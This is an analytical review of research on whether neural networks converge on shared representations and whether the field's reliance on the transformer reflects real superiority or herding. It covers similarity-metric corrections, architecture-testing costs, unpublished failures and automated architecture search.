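*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that bigger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Longer vectors increase the similarity expected by chance, especially on CKA. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

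The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold t that scores would exceed by chance only about 5% of the time. If the original score s is above t, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t); otherwise it is zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one.

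Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between the language model's ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between its ability and neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

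In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can cause the loss. They use a formula for the average CKA of shuffled pairs,

√(P₁ × P₂)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and P is roughly the number of directions over which a layer's vectors spread. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with a P of 30 score about 0.03 by chance, and two layers with a P of 300 score about 0.29. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance score, but the highest real score may come from other layers. The correction can then subtract too much, and more so in larger models if their layers spread out more.

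In Meta's LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85, on a scale where 1 means the score always rises with size. In Pythia, a family of small research models, real scores grew faster than the threshold, and the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families tested. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

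The evidence for the local trend isn't completely solid either. Like Huh and colleagues, the team normally cut off extreme values before comparing vectors. Without that step, the trend in neighbor overlap at the middle layers of one family, BLOOMZ, went from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the four families also had only three model sizes each, and three scores fall in perfect order by chance one time in six.

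### Neighbors, distances and fine detail

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing local and global measures mixes up two differences. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After correction for chance, this score also generally rose with model size.

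They then gave each shared link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differs by 10% counts for 0.39. The local score fell to 39% of its original level at this setting and to 6% at one ten times as strict, and the global score fell by similar amounts. Typical length differences of 10 to 20% would produce roughly those figures. The scores also grew less with model size as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models are converging much more on which things belong together (structure) than on how far apart things are (geometry).

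However, their global measure may mostly repeat the local one. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbor.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that 1,024 images are too few to show detailed agreement. If a collection has only two cars, any sensible model will make them neighbors. In a collection of millions, a vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million images, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable. The rise in overlap with language ability also leveled off in recent models.

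Shi and colleagues point out that finding the same ten neighbors among 15 million images is a much stricter test than finding them among 1,024, so part of the drop was to be expected. But their measurements, on up to 16,384 images, show that the drop also depends on which models are compared. The percentages below are calculated from the slopes they report.

| Models compared | Typical change in overlap when the collection doubles |
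|---|---|
| Pythia models that differ only in their random start | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated models | −50% |

Vision and language models share broad categories but disagree on much of the detail. If two models organized everything identically, their overlap would not fall.

### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They then repeated the comparison using the same architectures with random parameters, to see how similar the networks were before training. The untrained networks were more alike, with an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Their five-nearest-neighbor overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

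Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design and that training makes models less alike. If so, models' internal representations would be similar largely because developers chose similar designs, whether by copying each other or by finding what worked, and the similarity would not be evidence of a shared picture of reality.

A high score on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are, doesn't by itself show that models converge. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reported a CKA of 0.99 for two random image networks, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it. Similar inputs stay similar after passing through a random network, so any two random networks seem alike. After a correction for the inputs' own similarity,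 the random pair's score fell to 0.43, well below the trained pair's.

Usama and Chang made no such correction. They also didn't subtract a chance level, which can be high for 800 inputs and vectors with more than a thousand entries. Their result may depend on the choice of layers too. In the middle layers of trained models, they report an average CKA of 0.944, which is higher than the figure for untrained models.

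The neighbor result is harder to dismiss, because chance would give an overlap of less than 0.01, but it may not come from the transformer design. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different styles and formats. Two school math problems share many words, and a random network will tend to place them close together for that reason alone. Untrained networks could therefore agree on neighbors without having learned anything, while training may lead networks to group the problems differently. Separating the effect of the design from that of the inputs would require testing untrained networks that aren't transformers.

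The untrained comparison does show that a high similarity score means little without a baseline. Two results from the trained models also fit the view that much of the agreement comes from the input. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became detectable and 0.274 in the layers after, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If they were converging because they understood the world correctly, one would expect the reverse, which appeared only on math problems.

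### Architecture against training organization

Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026) concludes that architectural family predicted how closely models' internal representations aligned better than training organization or data source did. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared Alibaba's Qwen2, Microsoft's Phi-3, Mistral 7B and Google's FLAN-T5. In the first three, each token draws only on earlier tokens. In the part of FLAN-T5 that the study examined, tokens also draw on later ones. Similarity in the middle layers, measured by CKA, was 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three models, but only 0.01 to 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5.

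This is weak evidence. The paper's November revision calls the result inconclusive when measured by neighbor overlap, which was 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three models and 0.10 to 0.40 for pairs that included FLAN-T5. Each model also came from a different developer, so the study can't measure how much sharing a developer would matter. FLAN-T5 differed in its training objective as well as its attention, so attention may not be what set it apart.

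Cárdenas Piepereit also tested untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 after, but neighbor overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Usama and Chang found the opposite change in overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit's inputs may explain the difference. They were pairs of words and phrases with related meanings but different spellings, so untrained networks had little shared wording to detect.

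The formula that Shi and colleagues use suggests that both CKA scores, 0.81 and 0.01, may be close to what unrelated vectors would produce. The scores are based on at most 48 words and phrases. For 48, the formula gives a chance score close to 1 if the vectors spread evenly in every direction, and about 0.02 (1/47) if a single direction dominates. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low score after training to a few very large entries that dominate the vectors.

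Similar representations also aren't necessarily interchangeable. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's representations into another's. For pairs among the first three models, the network picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time. But inserting the translated representation into the second model as it wrote had a reliable effect in only one of the three pairs.

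### Which comparisons could have shown disagreement

Agreement between models is strong evidence of discovery only if the models could easily have disagreed. Suppose two good models would agree 90% of the time if there were one best way to represent text, and two transformers trained on much the same web pages would agree 85% of the time even if there weren't. Seeing those transformers agree would multiply the odds that a best way exists by only 90/85, or about 1.06. If models with different designs and training data would agree only 30% of the time without a best way, their agreement would triple the odds. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of models matters more than the number of pairs compared.

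| Models compared | Different design? | Different training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Pythia with different random starts | No | No | Larger copies slowly converge, the smallest don't |
| Language models from different companies | Slightly | Partly | High similarity, but higher still without training |
| Pythia and Mamba | Yes | No | Similar neighbors, different overall arrangement |
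| OLMo and Mamba | Yes | Partly | Far above chance, but below pairs of transformers |
| Vision and language models | Partly | Yes | Agreement on broad categories |

Models with the same design and training data can still differ. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of five copies of Pythia, trained from different random seeds, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training the copies became more alike, because they had learned little more than how common each word is. Their predictions diverged as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start. This fits the idea that larger networks are more likely to reach a shared solution, but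 the study compared the models' outputs, not their representations.

Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, is a better test of whether the transformer architecture makes models alike. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared it with Pythia, using models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Pythia's vectors vary mostly along a single direction, while Mamba's spread out much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid, each attention layer pushed the vectors toward one direction, and the Mamba layers after it spread them out again. But Pythia and Mamba largely agreed on which of 10,000 tokens were neighbors, and did so after only about 4% of Pythia's training. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) mentions an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that also found broad agreement between the features of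 a small Mamba model and Pythia.

Attention therefore can't be the main reason these models group tokens in similar ways. The main reason could still be their shared training data or their shared task of predicting the next token.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers, including some trained on other collections of text. In the final layer, pairs that included Mamba had an average nearest-neighbor match of 0.230 on one set of inputs and 0.306 on another, compared with 0.388 and 0.474 for pairs of transformers. The weakest pair, Mamba and OLMo, still agreed 35 to 43 times as often as chance. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. So a shared design seems to increase agreement in the final layer, but most of the agreement doesn't depend on it.

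Among language models, Mamba and OLMo come closest to meeting the condition, since they differ in both design and training data. But large text collections all draw heavily on the same web, so differently named datasets are less distinct than they appear. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. Newer models also have a common source through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

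Vision and language models meet the condition for data much better, and their agreement is the best evidence for the hypothesis. But many of the vision models tested are also transformers, so the designs are only partly independent. The agreement is also coarse. People took the photos and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model could have picked up human categories rather than anything deeper about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues similarly that models can have similar internal structures without representing the same reality.

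Even if the agreement comes from the world, or from human descriptions of it, that wouldn't show that developers were right to choose the transformer. Mamba and Pythia have very different layers but group tokens in much the same way, which suggests that the choice of layer has little effect on how a model groups them. This is more consistent with the designs working about equally well than with developers having found the best one, although neighbor overlap wouldn't show the difference in retrieval that direct tests have found.

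A small experiment could separate the effects of architecture and training data more cleanly. Researchers could train a transformer and a recurrent network on each of two collections of text that don't overlap, and include untrained versions as a baseline. If networks trained on the same collection resemble each other more than networks with the same architecture do, data matter more than architecture. If all four trained networks are about equally alike, and much more alike than the untrained ones, a shared architecture or shared documents would not easily explain the similarity.

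## How many alternatives have been tried

Competition can only select from designs that somebody has built and tested. If most possible designs never got a fair test, the transformer has beaten only the few that did. Researchers publish many new designs but test very few of them on large models.

### The ArchSpace survey

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,919 papers on language-model architecture from November 2023 to October 2026, or about 80 a month. To be counted, a paper had to change a model's internal computation and report an experiment. Universities and independent researchers working without outside partners wrote about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations. Their papers averaged at most about 12 citations each, compared with at least 55 for the others.

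Wang and colleagues label the other group "work involving industry", which includes any work with at least one author from a company, a government body, an independent institute or a non-profit. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Qwen's models, would count because an MIT student developed it with Nvidia researchers. The ArchSpace paper itself would count too, since several of its authors work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

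*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding. Industry-funded papers also cited one another disproportionately, but only by about 2%, far too little to explain the difference. The gap may exist partly because companies can test ideas on large models, and other researchers sensibly give those results more weight. A good idea from a small group could then go unnoticed because nobody with a large budget has tried it.

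### What it would cost to test everything

Wang and colleagues propose a standard test for new designs. A researcher first trains small models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then trains a 1-billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens. This last run takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $2,000.

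One such run for each of the 2,919 papers would take about 3 million GPU-hours and cost $6 million. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 once. Tuning the settings separately for every design would raise the total to about $65 million, not counting the engineers' time, which a large lab could afford. Testing every design at V3's size would cost about $16 billion, so developers have to use small tests to decide which designs to test at a large size.

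### Why small tests can mislead

The usual way to choose a design is to fit a scaling law to small models and extend the curve to larger ones. Wang and colleagues did this for two designs that both use full attention in every fourth layer. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet in the Qwen3.5 design and sliding-window attention in the OLMo 3 design. The table gives the lowest error that each fitted curve predicts.

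| Training budget in FLOPs | Qwen3.5 design | OLMo 3 design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.465 | 3.515 | 0.050 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.037 | 3.081 | 0.044 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.714 | 2.741 | 0.026 |
| 10²¹ (beyond the fitted range) | 2.471 | 2.473 | 0.002 |

On these figures, Qwen's advantage almost disappears by 10²¹ FLOPs. But when the team trained larger models to check the curves, the predicted error was 0.31% too high for the biggest Qwen-style model and 0.49% too low for the biggest OLMo-style one. Correcting for both brings the difference back to about 0.02. The forecasts were very accurate, within half a percent, but two good designs can differ by less than that. Merrill and colleagues fitted curves to a similar pair for Olmo Hybrid, which implied an advantage that grows with model size.

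Stopping a test early is also risky because rankings can change near the end of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate and the error drops quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model 11 times with different settings. The run that was first before this final stage finished last, and the run that was eighth finished first. They were comparing settings, not architectures, but stopping a test of a new architecture at that point could be misleading in the same way.

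Some weaknesses don't appear in small models, as MiniMax found with its first hybrid. Results also depend partly on luck, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers judge machine-learning work, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can exceed the gains researchers report.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 groups test the same useless change, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If only successful groups publish, readers will see only positive results. Other groups may then build on the change, or spend money repeating a test that has already failed many times.

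A company has little reason to tell its rivals which ideas failed. Academics have trouble publishing failures because conferences prefer improvements and a failed test is hard to interpret. The idea being tested may only have needed different settings, as may have been the case with attention residuals.

Wang and colleagues complain that reports on new models rarely explain which ideas the developers abandoned, or why. Their platform asks contributors to submit failed trials along with their code and training logs, which other researchers review. This could help a lot, but only if people who have moved on to other projects take the time to write up what didn't work.

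### Has AI research narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used software to sort AI papers by topic. The range of topics grew strongly after 2012 but stopped growing around 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than the rest, though MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were also among the institutions with the narrowest research. Klinger and colleagues describe a problem similar to Banerjee's herd externality: a group that explores an unpopular method puts in all the time and money, but everyone benefits if the method works.

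Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, blame benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare their systems, for the field's concentration on one approach. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose sharply while those on rival methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson argue that if a higher score makes a paper publishable, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because some improvement was guaranteed.

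But benchmarks also helped an unpopular method win. Neural networks were out of favor in the early 2000s, and their clear victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest changed that. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. Benchmarks seem to discourage people from trying unusual methods that are still slightly behind, but they make a clearly better method hard to ignore.

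More recent studies also find that research has become more concentrated. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording and technical terms of papers overlap. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Some of the increase could come from format, because computer science papers increasingly share the same section headings.

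Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword before 2023. In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19% of that year's papers. Only 42 papers in 2025 were labeled "state space model", the family that includes Mamba, up from three in 2023. Reinforcement learning's share was about 6% in both 2017 and 2025, so language models have not crowded out every other topic.

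None of these studies counts architectures, and researchers can concentrate on language models while still trying thousands of ways to build them. The studies are better evidence that few researchers now work on entirely different approaches to AI.

### The critics' case

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks developers have followed one another too closely. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Calcalist, he said companies loved adding data and computing because it was a very low-risk way to invest, and so "everyone started to do the same thing". He also predicted that making models another 100 times bigger would help but wouldn't transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

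On this account, companies can judge the evidence correctly and still leave riskier ideas untried, because each prefers a reliable gain. According to Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Sutskever also suggested that showing a really different idea works may not require the largest possible computer. For example, Google trained the largest transformer in the 2017 paper on eight GPUs in three and a half days.

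Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has published very little. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in it and to supply enough hardware to increase its computing capacity tenfold. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes Sutskever as saying SSI studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. The company had not shown a product or given a public demonstration by then, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), though Nvidia had seen some of its research in private.

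Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's remark that a first model was days away, along with speculation that it could update its own parameters while reading. That would differ substantially from current models, whose parameters stay fixed after training. But it is unclear from the speculation how well the method works or whether the model is still a transformer.

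Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, said in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and had cut back his work on them. He argued that pressure from investors and competition among researchers had narrowed the field, even though it had more money and talent than ever. He recalled that before the transformer, researchers spent their time on small improvements to recurrent networks, much of which the new design made pointless. Researchers now refining the transformer could be in the same position.

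Jones's company, Sakana AI, has developed the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the timing of artificial neurons' activity carries information. Its developers first demonstrated it on small tasks such as solving mazes and classifying images, which don't show whether it would make a good language model.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, objects mainly to what models learn to predict. He wants them to predict abstract summaries of what will happen next instead of the exact next word or pixel. V-JEPA 2, which his group built at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video and could then help robot arms plan simple movements. But V-JEPA 2 is built from vision transformers, so someone could agree with LeCun's criticism of language models and still use the transformer architecture.

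Koch and Peterson quote LeCun's 2017 defense of deep learning, in which he compared researchers who wanted more theory to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. The comparison could now apply to researchers who stay with transformers because the software is ready.

### The labs' reply

The strongest objection to the critics is that developers have tried many alternatives, often in private. Outsiders know about Moonshot's failed variants and MiniMax's trouble with linear attention because people at both companies wrote about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have probably had many more such failures, but outsiders can't count them.

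Researchers have also tested some large departures from the standard design in public. Diffusion language models, for example, start with masked or scrambled text and refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One such model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and still uses a transformer. Dubach reports that it matches Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. It also does better than GPT-4o on tests that require recalling a fact in reverse.

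| What the developers changed | A public test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One component of a transformer | 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters | Two clear gains, one of which failed to train at 3 billion |
| Attention, in most layers | Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters | A strong model, with no full-attention version for comparison |
| Attention, in every layer | xLSTM, with up to 7 billion parameters | Lower error than a transformer with full attention |
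| Writing from left to right | LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters | About level with Llama 3 8B |
| Predicting exact words or pixels | V-JEPA 2, with about 1 billion parameters | Helps robots plan, but isn't comparable to a language model |

The labs and their critics can both be right. Developers have searched thoroughly among designs close to the transformer, and their failures are good evidence that small changes are unlikely to beat it. There is much less evidence about designs that differ in several ways at once. Private tests probably don't supply that evidence, because a company under pressure to release its next model has little reason to spend much on an idea that might take five years to produce results.

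### Letting computers search

Automated search could be a check on herding because it selects designs by their test results, not their popularity. Google tried it in 2019 with the Evolved Transformer. The program made random changes to a population of designs, trained each one briefly on translation, and kept the best for further changes. The best design added convolutions to the transformer and matched the large 2017 model's translation quality with 38% fewer parameters. Narang and colleagues later tested it on general language modeling, where its prediction error was no better than the standard design's.

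Google's Primer, from 2021, searched over much smaller operations, such as adding and multiplying, so it could in principle have found something unfamiliar. But it started from a transformer, and its two main discoveries were small changes to one. One squares the output of the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block, and the other mixes each query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it.

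At 500 million parameters, Primer needed a quarter as much training computation as Google's older T5 design to reach the same quality. Nvidia's Nemotron models now use squared ReLU, the activation function from Primer, but most open models still use SwiGLU. Labs may have ignored a useful result, or the gain may be much smaller over a newer transformer than it was over T5.

In 2025 researchers in China built ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed designs, wrote the code, trained small models and analyzed the results. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers reported that 106 of its linear-attention designs beat existing ones.

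With 1,773 designs tested, some will score well by luck. Even if all of them were equally good, we would expect the best score to beat the average by about 3.4 standard deviations because of random variation between runs. The team retested promising designs on larger models, which reduces the effect of luck, but those models had only a few hundred million parameters. The system also searched only within linear attention, and its best designs mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions.

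Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler tool called AutoResearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits a training program, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if it helps, and tries again. Dubach reports that the agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. The changes also worked on larger models and cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's quality by 11%.

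That saving is useful but tiny compared with the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Five-minute experiments also screen out any design that learns slowly at first but does better later.

Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves algorithms, made one of the GPU-style kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%, according to Dubach. Work like this could strengthen lock-in to the current design by making it faster to train, but such an agent could also write fast kernels for an unusual design.

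### How the old answer gets built in

A search can return to the transformer even if a better design exists. Suppose a new design needs two changes. The first alone raises the error by 0.02, the second alone raises it by 0.01, and the two together lower it by 0.05. A program that starts from a transformer and keeps only changes that help will reject each change, so it will never test them together. Searches like this may miss many good alternatives.

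Language models bring a further bias because they learn about architecture from published papers, which cover transformers far more than anything else and report hardly any of the failures. An agent trained on these papers will tend to propose designs researchers already like, and it may repeat experiments that labs have privately abandoned. Using many agents wouldn't help much if they were all trained on the same papers.

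Developers could reduce both problems by starting the search from several very different designs and letting each one improve for a while before comparing them. They would also have to give the agents records of failed experiments, which are the records companies are least likely to share.
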